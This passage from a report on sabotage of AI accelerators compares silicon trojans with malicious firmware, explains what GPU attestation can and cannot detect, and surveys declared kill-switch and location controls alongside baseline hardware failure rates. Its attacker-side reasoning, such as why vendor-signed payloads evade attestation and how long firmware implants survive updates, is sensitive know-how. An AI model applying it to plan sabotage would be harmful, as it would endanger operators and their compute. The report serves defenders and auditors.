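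Firmware can also wear out silicon, as happened by accident in Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors. In 2024 Intel traced crashes in these processors partly to faulty microcode, a kind of firmware inside the processor, which had been requesting too much voltage. Intel issued corrected microcode, but this could not repair processors that had already aged, and the company extended the warranty by two years. A saboteur who could change an accelerator's voltage requests would not need the rewired multipliers that Heidary and Joardar simulated. The damage would be just as permanent, and once the firmware had been replaced, the chip's circuits would match the original design.

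There is also a precedent for sabotage that produces wrong results. The security company SentinelOne has described old sabotage software called fast16 that altered the results of engineering calculations. SentinelOne says fast16 could also spread to other computers on the same site, so repeating a calculation on a second machine would give the same wrong answer. The account is evidence that somebody thought it worthwhile to cause hard-to-notice numerical errors, but it does not establish how much harm they did.

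These cases include devices that stopped working, triggers tied to a date or place, premature ageing and false results. Nobody has documented a comparable set of cases in silicon. This may be partly because investigators can copy and read software far more easily than they can trace billions of transistors. Home routers and modems are easier targets than data-centre GPUs, which check signatures on their firmware. The cases show that mass sabotage through software works, but not that a well-run accelerator fleet would be easy to hit.

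### What attestation can establish

Operators who worry about tampered firmware can ask a GPU for an attestation, a signed report of the firmware and settings it is running. The GPU computes a hash of each piece of firmware as it starts. A hash is a short number that changes if the firmware is altered even slightly. The checking software sends the GPU a fresh random number, so that an intruder can't replay an old report. The GPU signs this number and the hashes with a private key unique to that chip. The checking software then verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the vendor's list of approved versions.

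NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes an arrangement in which a model's owner encrypts the model and releases the key only after the evidence passes verification. An intruder who has installed modified GPU firmware would then never receive a usable copy.

A firmware hash contains no information about the chip's circuits. A GPU with a hardware trojan runs the same firmware as a clean one and produces the same hashes, so changing the list of approved firmware versions would not expose it. Its key and certificate are also genuine, because the chip came from the vendor's own production line.

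Attestation also cannot detect malicious firmware that the vendor signed. If a payload gets into an official release through an employee, a government order or a stolen signing key, the release's hashes go on the approved list. An auditor who initially saw a 5 percent chance that the release was malicious should still see a 5 percent chance after 20,000 clean reports, because the reports would be clean with or without the payload. Intel's faulty microcode was an authentic release, so checking its origin would not have revealed the fault.

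Another weakness is that a GPU typically measures its firmware when it starts, while Eclypsium changed a model's weights after they had loaded. A report also covers only the parts it was designed to cover, so a clean report from a GPU doesn't rule out tampering in the BMC, which can turn the GPU off.

Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026), a sales document, proposes a broader check that scans GPUs, host processors and BMCs after every job and compares their firmware with more than 15 million known good images. This would be useful against implants like the one Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* warns about, a lasting backdoor in the BMC firmware of NVIDIA's DGX servers. But it too would miss sabotage in an official release, because the known good images presumably include whatever the vendor published.

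Even so, attestation makes signed sabotage riskier for the attacker. Attestation reports record which firmware version each GPU was running, and every customer's servers hold copies of that version. If GPUs with one version fail together, investigators know which file to analyze, and the attacker cannot recall the copies.

### Silicon and firmware side by side

The table separates vendor-signed firmware from an intruder's access to the host or BMC because the two require different access and attestation works differently for each. The entries on time and cost are rough judgments, since nobody has published a budget for either kind of attack.

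| | Altered silicon | Malicious firmware that the vendor signed | Intruder on the host or BMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The chip's designer, a supplier of circuit blocks, or the factory | The vendor's developers, build system or signing key | The management network, a privileged account or an unpatched flaw |
| Lead time | Usually years | Weeks to months, depending on when operators install updates | Minutes to months |
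| Cost | Highest, and a mistake may need a new production run | Low for the vendor, high for an outsider | Usually lowest |
| Targeting | Every chip with the altered design, whoever buys it | A product, a version or even single serial numbers | Chosen servers |
| Reversibility | Replace the chip, or find a way to block the trigger | Install a clean version, unless the payload did physical damage | Remove the intruder and restore the software; bricked boards need repair |
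| Survival of a reinstall | Survives everything | Survives a new operating system but not clean firmware | Survives only if the intruder reached the BMC or boot firmware |
| Visibility to attestation | None | The report shows an approved version | Visible if measured firmware changed, invisible if only memory did |

A vendor can target particular customers by sending them different firmware, or by writing one version that reads the chip's serial number and acts only on certain machines. Silicon allows much less targeting, because vendors use the same chip design in many products. The H20, for example, is widely understood to be a cut-down version of the Hopper chip that NVIDIA sold to American companies. A kill switch built into its circuits would probably also be present in American data centres, where a rival who discovered how to trigger it could use it.

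Mistakes are also more serious for an attacker in silicon. An attacker who finds that a firmware payload hangs on one server model can correct it in the next release, but nobody can correct a trojan in chips that have already shipped. The attacker may also have no way to test the trojan at scale before it has to work.

### When an attacker would still choose silicon

Altering the silicon makes most sense for an attacker who has access to the chip's design or manufacture but not to the vendor's signing key. A state with influence over a factory or a supplier of circuit blocks could be in this position. It could not publish an official update, and a careful operator might keep it off the management network. An altered chip would then be its most durable means of access, because the operator would install the chip willingly and no later update would remove the alteration.

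The longer an intruder plans to wait before using an implant, the stronger the case for putting it in silicon rather than firmware. Suppose an intruder hides an implant in a fleet's BMC firmware, the operator updates that firmware every three months, and each update has a 10 percent chance of removing the implant. The chance that it survives n updates is 0.9^n, or about 19 percent after four years and 16 updates. If the alternative is a silicon trojan that updates can't remove but that has only a 50 percent chance of working, firmware is the better choice through the sixth update and silicon is better from the seventh, at 21 months. These percentages are invented, but a longer wait favors silicon whenever updates can remove the firmware implant.

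The calculation leaves out the large advantage that an intruder who loses a firmware implant can try again. CVE-2024-54085 closely resembled a flaw from two years earlier, so an intruder who lost access when operators patched the older flaw could have returned through the newer one. An attacker who expects new flaws to keep appearing has less reason to spend years on a silicon trojan. Silicon is therefore the better choice only against operators who patch quickly and isolate their management networks well, or against a target the attacker may get only one chance to reach.

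An air gap gives a silicon trojan less of an advantage over sabotaged firmware than it seems to. An isolated operator still imports official firmware to fix bugs, such as the counter fault that hung NVIDIA's B300 systems, so sabotaged firmware signed by the vendor can get in. An operator could refuse all updates after delivery, but the firmware already on the machines could also contain a payload. A silicon trojan in an isolated fleet also still needs a trigger, and the attacker has to get its timing right and keep it from firing by accident.

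Secrecy is a better argument for silicon. Customers and researchers can study firmware, as NVIDIA's team did when it found the 18 BMC flaws without the source code, although encryption can make a GPU's firmware harder to read. Examining circuits requires expensive equipment and usually destroys the chip. However, a firmware payload can erase itself after use, while a silicon trojan remains in every chip the customer owns. An attacker would therefore lean towards silicon if they feared discovery before the attack more than the investigation afterwards, and towards firmware otherwise.

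Attackers could also combine a change to the silicon with malicious firmware. A small change to the circuit that checks signatures could let the chip accept firmware the vendor never signed, and the attacker could write the payload years later. A2, the analogue trojan from Michigan, similarly did no damage itself but gave a program more privileges. Investigators might mistake the altered signature-checking circuit for an ordinary bug. But the attacker would need access both to the factory and, later, to the servers.

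None of these reasons applies well to a vendor, or to a government that can compel one. A vendor holds the signing key, can target individual customers and can withdraw a payload if it starts to look risky. If China's suspicions about the H20 were correct and NVIDIA had knowingly added a remote shutdown, firmware would have been the more sensible place for it. An auditor who distrusts the vendor should therefore start with the firmware and the update channel. Paying for an examination of the chip itself makes more sense when the auditor distrusts the factory.

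## Listing the controls that vendors and governments openly hold or want

An operator should list the openly declared controls on its accelerators before looking for hidden ones, because the symptoms can be identical. An auditor will find some of these declared controls in the firmware and the update channel. Vendors sell software that slows a chip when its licence lapses, administrators set power limits, and governments want more ways to track exported chips. If a technician caps GPU power during a heatwave and never removes the cap, the telemetry looks much as it would if a hidden payload were throttling the chips.

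For each control, the operator should record what activates it, what it does, who can lift it and which log records its use. If a group of machines slows down and the licence log shows refusals that began at the same time, the operator can probably stop looking for other causes. If every licence was valid, the operator has ruled out one innocent cause with little effort.

### Virtual GPUs that slow down without a licence

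NVIDIA licenses virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes how an unlicensed machine slows down in steps. CUDA, in the table, is NVIDIA's platform for running general computations on its GPUs.

| Time since the machine started | Graphics | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
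| After 20 minutes | At most 15 frames per second | CUDA programs run more slowly |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second | CUDA stops working |

The restrictions disappear once the machine gets a licence, according to NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference*. Since the steps are timed from the last start, a restart should also bring back full speed for another 20 minutes. An operator who didn't know about the licence would see the same pattern as with a planted counter: machines that slow down, recover after a restart and slow down again.

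Licences can run out by accident. A virtual machine borrows one from a licence server when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. If the machine stops without shutting down properly, the licence stays on loan for seven days (NVIDIA, 2025). A test system that abandons 100 machines a day would therefore use up a pool of 500 licences in five days, and every new machine after that would slow down 20 minutes after starting. NVIDIA's current documentation also lists a known fault in which licensing fails after an upgrade of the Linux graphics driver. An operator who saw machines slow down just after a driver update would naturally suspect that the update was malicious.

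This scheme shows that a vendor can ship time-triggered throttling for data-centre GPUs and lift it over a network. It is poor evidence that anyone could hide such a throttle for years. The longest delay is one day, so a tester who left an unlicensed machine running over a weekend would discover the throttle, and the documentation describes it. The throttle also depends on NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine, so it doesn't show that the circuits contain a timer. The licensed products in the guide are for office desktops and graphics workstations, and a server that uses its GPUs directly for training would not normally need them. In some other deployments NVIDIA relies on the contract alone to enforce the licence, so a missing licence cannot explain a slowdown there.

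### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, so NVIDIA made its new GeForce RTX 3060 detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed to about half, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* recounts. Notebookcheck put the limited card at 25 million mining calculations, called hashes, per second and the unlimited one at 45 to 50 million.

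NVIDIA had told journalists that the RTX 3060's mining limit was "not just a driver thing" and relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. But about a month after the launch, a test version of the driver restored full mining speed without changing the chip or the firmware. In TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, NVIDIA spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said the driver had inadvertently included internal development code that removed the limiter in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but miners had already copied it. TechPowerUp reported that mining programs later got around the limit on other cards.

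The limiter is good evidence that a vendor can slow one type of work and leave the rest alone. A standard speed test would miss a throttle of this kind, so a fleet operator has to time the jobs it cares about.

The episode is weaker evidence about hidden triggers in AI accelerators. Mining repeats the same calculation for days, which makes it unusually easy to recognise, whereas two training jobs can differ in model, number format and software. NVIDIA had also announced the limit, and a miner who lost half the expected speed would have noticed anyway. The episode doesn't show that silicon can enforce such a limit independently of the driver, since a new driver was enough to remove it. But the mistake does show that one driver release can remove a throttle from every card that installs it, and a release could as easily add one.

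### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence monitors chips but does not control them. The operator installs a software agent on each server. The agent collects data on power draw, temperature, errors and the state of the links between GPUs, and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The operator gets a dashboard, alerts and suggested repairs. The service can also detect where the chips are, a feature that drew attention in 2025 and was reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

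The service also requests an attestation from each GPU daily or whenever the operator asks, though a clean report is no evidence about the circuits. NVIDIA offers this firmware check only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so owners of older Hopper chips get only the monitoring.

When NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025, it stated that the service cannot modify a GPU's configuration or operation, and repeated that its GPUs have no kill switches. The first statement is much easier to check, because NVIDIA has published the agent's source code and an operator can save a sample of the output locally to see what the agent sends. An operator could also cut the agent's connection on a few servers for a week and see whether their speed changes. Neither test covers the driver or the firmware, which can change how a GPU runs.

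NVIDIA decided on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States must use the service to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The service will also help the department apply export rules that took effect on 19 November. Those rules require a licence to ship advanced accelerators to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies in countries barred from buying the chips.

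A provider that stopped reporting would presumably risk losing its next shipment, but not the chips it already has. The requirement means that regular outbound messages from these servers to NVIDIA are now expected, so the messages alone are not a sign of a hidden command channel. But they reveal the fleet's size, condition and location, which would help anyone planning to attack it.

### An off-switch in every part of the chip

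Some researchers want AI chips to have an off-switch that everyone knows about. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" in each accelerator. Each block performs a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, but only while it has a valid licence.

A block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to an authoriser, which could be a national regulator or a group of countries. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and, if it is valid, adds to its allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero. The random number is 128 bits long, so the chance that an old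 licence would match a new request is negligible.

Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, because the chip stops unless someone keeps approving it. An ordinary off signal could not reach a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100.

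The proposal is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. Petrie's main example of an adversary is a secret, privately funded project with a billion dollars and hardware expertise. The harder case is a state that possesses the chips. Either might want to train a dangerous AI system on stolen or smuggled hardware. To use such a chip, the adversary would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

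Petrie's earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), relied on security features that chips already have. It would be quicker to introduce, but an attacker might need to defeat only one mechanism. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the embedded blocks with a third option, a single guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The enclosure is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure, while the blocks are redundant but exposed across the chip.

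NVIDIA's objection from the H20 dispute, that attackers could exploit any kill switch, was also an answer to policymakers who wanted such switches in exported chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Petrie accepts part of the objection, since one of the design's stated goals is that nobody can misuse the blocks to stop legitimate work, steal data or alter results. The paper replies to the main dangers as follows:

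| Event | Effect on a legitimate owner | Petrie's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the signing key | The chips keep working, but thieves can license stolen ones | Require several parties to sign together, and use different keys for different batches |
| Someone destroys every copy of the key | Every chip stops for good | Keep encrypted backups in several countries or regions |
| Someone cuts the link to the authoriser | Chips stop as their licences run out | Issue licences that last for days, and carry new ones by satellite or on storage devices |
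| Someone tampers with the blocks during design or manufacture | A hidden flaw could stop the chips | Audit the design, and take apart and photograph a sample of chips |

These replies are more convincing against thieves than against saboteurs, because a thief has to forge approval or defeat thousands of blocks, while a saboteur only has to keep approval from arriving. Long licences help only while the power stays on, since every block returns to zero at power-on. An attacker who cut both the licence link and the electricity could leave a whole fleet unusable when the power came back, even if its licences had days left to run. Routine restarts protect against planted counters, but each one would also need fresh licences.

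Sharing the key among several parties also has a drawback. If any three of five keyholders can approve a licence, a thief needs three keys, and a saboteur must stop three keyholders from signing. If all five must sign, theft is harder, but any one of them can stop every chip. Separate keys for each batch would limit the damage, but Petrie wants the public key fixed in the circuitry during manufacture, so a new key would need a changed mask.

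A declared off-switch would also make failures harder to diagnose. Busy blocks would use up their allowances sooner than idle ones, so a chip whose licence was running out might fail in one part first. Depending on the design, the operator might see a hang or wrong results. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use. The chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes for each licensing round, and operators of air-gapped data centres worry that the same channel might leak secrets.

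Nobody has announced an accelerator with such blocks, and Petrie notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture. An operator can leave them off a list of current controls but should ask about them before buying the next generation of chips. Supporters reasonably argue that a public, audited switch is safer than a secret one. Whether it is safer than no switch depends on how likely large-scale theft is compared with an attack on the licensing system, and nobody has good estimates of either.

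### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the US bill on tracking exported chips, and it would not give anyone an off-switch. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost the government $12 million through 2031. On 28 June, Representative Bill Huizenga filed a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The details below come from that version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), and the final wording may differ.

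The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips exported from the United States or moved between or within foreign countries. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but it need not be part of the chip. The bill allows inspections at the customer's site, regular confirmations from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for, or location checks by software or firmware.

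The location checks use a trusted server in a known place, which sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is weak evidence of distance, because congestion can also delay a message from a nearby chip.

The amendment states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in permitted places. The amendment also does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips in the United States.

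This is weaker than a ban, because a vendor could still add a kill switch voluntarily and the amendment leaves the Commerce Department's other enforcement powers unchanged. Two years after enactment, the department would begin annual assessments of stronger mechanisms, which could include ways to prevent unauthorised use. Petrie's blocks are meant to do this, although the clause on kill switches would apply to the stronger mechanisms too. Congressman Foster's separate plan for an operating licence is much closer to a declared off-switch.

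The deadlines have become longer. The original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days for the first requirement, while the committee's version allows a year (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. The committee's version also said the final rule must require reports to the Commerce Department when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be. The June amendment softens this too, saying only that the rule may require them.

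As of 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not law. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three China-focused export measures to the defence bill. The House passed its version of that bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-November lawmakers were still negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the year-end defence package, with the final text due in December (Rehman). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip-export bills for the package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). If the final text includes the act, the act will probably become law, since Congress almost always passes the defence bill.

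An operator outside the United States should therefore plan for location checks, inspections or both. But if a chip stops after a failed location check, nothing in the June text would explain the stoppage, so the operator should treat it as unexplained until the vendor accounts for it.

### The US military's demand that nobody hold a switch

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

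The clause was probably written with AI models in mind. Fudan University cites an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that links the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. But the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) counts chips, servers and accelerators among the layers of AI technology that agencies must secure. It lists AI systems as a separate layer, so a lawyer could argue that the ban on disabling AI systems does not cover chips. In practice, though, a kill switch in an accelerator would disable any system running on it, and an agency that ignored the chips would struggle to meet the memorandum's goal.

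Agencies enforce the policy mainly through contracts. They must write the condition into contracts or find another way to meet it, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law allows. They can grant exceptions for up to a year. An agency can use a contract to punish a vendor that disables a system, but a vendor that holds the signing key for a GPU's firmware can still write an update that stops the GPU. To prevent this, the agency would have to control which updates reach its machines and test each one first, and even this would not protect against a payload already in the chips on delivery.

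NSPM-11 and the Chip Security Act do not conflict, because tracking an exported chip does not disable it. Petrie's off-switch would be harder to reconcile with NSPM-11. Vendors sell much the same chips at home and abroad, so those in American military data centres might also contain the licence-checking blocks. NSPM-11 would permit this if the government knew and approved, but the military would then depend on a licensing system that an adversary would have strong reason to attack. The government could hold the keys for its own chips, or buy a version without the blocks, which would require a separate production run.

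## Recording how accelerators fail when nobody is attacking

A fleet of 20,000 accelerators can have several failures a day without any attacker. To judge whether a run of failures is suspicious, an operator first needs to know how often its chips normally fail, which parts go wrong and what each fault looks like in the logs. Published figures are a useful starting point, but they differ so much between fleets that an operator also has to keep its own records from the first day.

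### How the failure rate changes with age

A failure rate is the share of working chips that fail in a given period, usually a year. Reliability engineers expect it to start high, because chips with defects that factory tests missed fail in the first weeks or months. The rate then stays lower and roughly steady for a long period, until the transistors wear out and it rises again.

Engineers often describe these changes with the Weibull formula:

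h(t) = (k/λ) · (t/λ)^(k−1)

Here h is the failure rate at age t, λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The rate falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. With k = 0.5, 16-week-old chips fail at a quarter of the rate of one-week-old chips. With k = 3, the rate quadruples each time the age doubles. An operator can estimate k from its own fleet, but only if it knows the ages of the chips that failed and of those still working.

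Reports from new clusters fit the early part of this curve. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate on a cluster of thousands of GPUs from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by tackling recurring faults such as memory errors. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) report that the rate of training failures on Meta's tens of thousands of AMD MI350X GPUs has more than halved from its peak. *SIGMA* (2025) also describes frequent disruptions on accelerators early in their life. In the first two cases, engineers were fixing faults as well as weeding out weak chips, so age alone does not explain the improvement.

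A burst of failures soon after a new accelerator model arrives is therefore weak evidence of sabotage. Much less public evidence exists about how older chips fail, because most fleet studies cover only weeks or months. An operator that bought all its chips together should still expect them to start wearing out around the same time.

### Meta's Llama 3 run as a starting point

The best-known public figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, a large language model, on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, which makes 220. The failure rate follows from these numbers:

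- 220 / 54 = 4.1 GPU failures a day
- 16,384 × 54 / 365 = 2,424 GPU-years of operation
- 220 / 2,424 = 9.1 percent of GPUs a year

The last figure probably overstates how many GPUs Meta had to replace. Meta counted events that stopped the job, and one GPU can stop a job several times or work again after a reset.

The count also depends on what an operator includes. Adding the GPU's on-chip memory, control processor, heat sensors and silent data corruption raises it to 268, or 64 percent of all interruptions. The paper's text gives 58.7 percent because its table lists 148 out of 419 as 30.1 percent instead of 35 percent.

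### How rates have changed on newer fleets

Meta has since reported 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). The rate for the Llama 3 run works out at 3.8 if each server held eight GPUs. On the same assumption, the table converts both rates into interruptions per 100 GPUs a year. PCIe connects a server's main processor to devices such as GPUs and drives.

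| Cause | Llama 3 run | Later Meta run |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 17.3 | 10.5 |
| Faulty GPU computation | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| PCIe devices | Not listed | 1.9 |
| Network switches and cables | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Silent corruption and other numerical errors | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Memory is now the leading cause of interruptions, even though its rate has fallen slightly, because faults in GPU computation fell by almost 90 percent. Salpekar and colleagues credit that drop to work on specific failure modes and to removing malfunctioning GPUs quickly. The figure for faulty GPUs and their memory fell from 9.1 percent to 3.2 percent. Some of the PCIe faults were also in GPUs, and counting all of them would raise the new figure to 5.1 percent.

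Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, a later generation than the H100, over 55 days in 2025. The GPU driver reported an error code for ten of the cluster's 17 failures. Those ten amount to 13 per 100 GPUs a year, but with so few events the true rate could easily be half or nearly double that. Five of the ten were faults in the NVLink connections between GPUs, which the 9 percent figure from Llama 3 may not include. The sample is too small to show that the B200 is less reliable than the H100.

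Other comparisons come second-hand. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month. If IBM was counting servers with eight GPUs, this is close to the Llama 3 rate, which works out at about 6 percent of servers a month. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100 as on the older A100.

Even one company's failure rate may not hold for a larger cluster. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that size. An operator who assumed the lower rate would see nearly three times as many failures as expected and might start looking for an attacker.

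### What ordinary faults look like

Accelerator memory stores extra check bits that let the chip correct one wrong bit and detect two. After an error it cannot correct, a recent NVIDIA GPU replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare, and the data-centre models also stop any program using the bad data. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. These two responses protected applications there from 70.6 percent of uncorrectable errors. When they failed, the errors could persist, and one GPU kept producing them for 17 days because nobody noticed and reset it.

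Cui and colleagues also found memory to be over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU. This seems to contradict Meta's finding, but their Delta study counted logged errors, excluding those the chip had corrected, while Meta counted interruptions to a job that used every GPU hard for weeks. Delta's A100s and A40s were busy about half the time or less.

Two other faults on Delta could be mistaken for a kill switch or deliberate throttling. The GPU's system processor, a small controller that takes over work from the driver, sometimes stopped responding. More than 99 percent of these errors left the GPU unusable until a reboot, and one recovery took 23 hours. Errors in communication with the power-management unit could leave a GPU unable to change its clock speed.

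Link faults are easier to miss. NVLink checks each message and resends it if it arrives damaged, and 34 percent of the jobs that encountered an NVLink error on Delta still finished. On the network between servers, the software may hide a fault. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a GPU's network adapter failed in Amazon's training clusters, the communication software sent that GPU's traffic through another GPU's adapter and raised no hardware alarm. Each training step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4. The fault was visible in the traffic counts, which showed one adapter carrying twice its normal load.

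Estimates of how often links fail differ widely. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that if each link lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs will have its first failure within half an hour. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that Alibaba measured a monthly failure rate of 0.057 percent for links between servers and switches. At that rate, 100,000 links would produce a failure about every 13 hours.

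An overheating GPU can lose much of its clock speed. Liu and colleagues recorded 1.93 GHz at 50 °C and 1.38 GHz at 77 °C, a drop of 29 percent. The usual utilisation figure does not show this because it measures how much of the time a chip is busy, not how fast it works. In a case from *SysOM-AI* (2026), every GPU in a group showed 100 percent utilisation although one was running slowly because of heat, and fixing the cooling raised training speed by 30 percent. A short test can also miss the problem. *Green500* (2026) describes servers that performed as well as healthy ones at first and slowed only after two or three test runs without a break to cool.

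Power faults can be even harder to notice. Liu and colleagues found servers that drew 10 to 15 percent less power than the cluster average and did less work, although their utilisation and clock speeds looked normal. They suggest worn cables and faulty power distribution units as possible causes. A payload that limited power would produce much the same readings.

Timing each part of a job helps to distinguish these faults. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for clusters of over 10,000 GPUs, lists which parts each fault slows. A GPU with a reduced clock is slow at all its calculations, a weak NVLink connection slows only data exchange within a server, and an overloaded host processor slows every phase of work on that machine.

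A failure's symptom alone is a poor guide to its cause. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced the causes of a month of incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Of 26 hangs, 21 came from the infrastructure and five from users' code. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program tries to use memory it shouldn't, 41 came from users' code. An auditor who sees a hang should therefore check what software changed that day before suspecting the chip.

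### Slow machines in large jobs

In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025), Lin, Jiang and colleagues measured how much slow workers delayed training at ByteDance. They analysed 3,079 training jobs from January to May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. For each job, they replaced the recorded times of slow operations with typical ones and simulated how long the job would then have taken. Of these jobs, 42.5 percent took at least 10 percent longer than in the simulation. The delays wasted 10.4 percent of all GPU-hours. In a fleet of 20,000 accelerators, that would equal the work of 2,080 chips.

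Faulty machines explained more than half of the delay in only 1.7 percent of the slowed jobs, or about 22 jobs. Uneven division of the work was a much more common cause, for example when the GPUs running a model's last layers had more to calculate than the others. But the few jobs with faulty machines took three times as long as they should have, compared with 1.28 times for the average slowed job. ByteDance screens its machines before use, so the 1.7 percent figure covers only the faults that screening missed.

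Other clusters have had more trouble with hardware. Lablup cites a study of clusters with over 10,000 GPUs in which 59 percent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs ran into components that were working but slow. Those jobs were delayed by about 35 percent on average. Network quality may explain part of the difference, since Lin and colleagues attribute ByteDance's few communication delays to ample bandwidth and careful tuning.

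A few machines can cause most of a cluster's problems. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Operators had repeatedly excluded two of the three because training on them had slowed down. They noticed the slowdown only by comparing one training session with another, because they did not record how long each step took.

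Healthy chips also differ in speed. *PRISM* (2025) timed the same matrix multiplication on more than 20,000 NVIDIA GPUs from four generations and found variation of 1.64 to 14.04 percent. *Lit Silicon* (2025) found that uneven heat within a server makes some GPUs run slower than others on identical work. Since a healthy chip may run 5 percent slower than its neighbour, a 5 percent drop from its own speed last month is a better reason to investigate.

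Reducing ordinary variation makes deliberate throttling easier to see. Amazon's Guard system, which tests servers before they join a job and times training steps, reduced the variation in step time between runs from 20 percent to 1 percent. A 5 percent slowdown across the whole fleet would go unnoticed with 20 percent variation but would be obvious with 1 percent.

### Silent data corruption

Large operators have published on silent data corruption for several years. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a faulty processor that sometimes calculated a file's size as zero. The software treated the file as empty and skipped it, so data went missing without an error message. Google later reported such events "every week or two", according to the reference page *silent data corruption*. The Llama 3 run had six in 54 days, or one every nine days on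 average.

Meta (2025) now puts the rate of faulty chips at about one in 1,000, compared with one in a million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about. At that rate, a fleet of 20,000 accelerators would contain about 20 faulty chips, and most jobs on 1,024 chips would include at least one. The fault may appear only with certain data, voltages or temperatures, and some chips pass every test for months before they start to fail. So a chip that begins to give wrong answers long after delivery is behaving as ordinary defective chips do.

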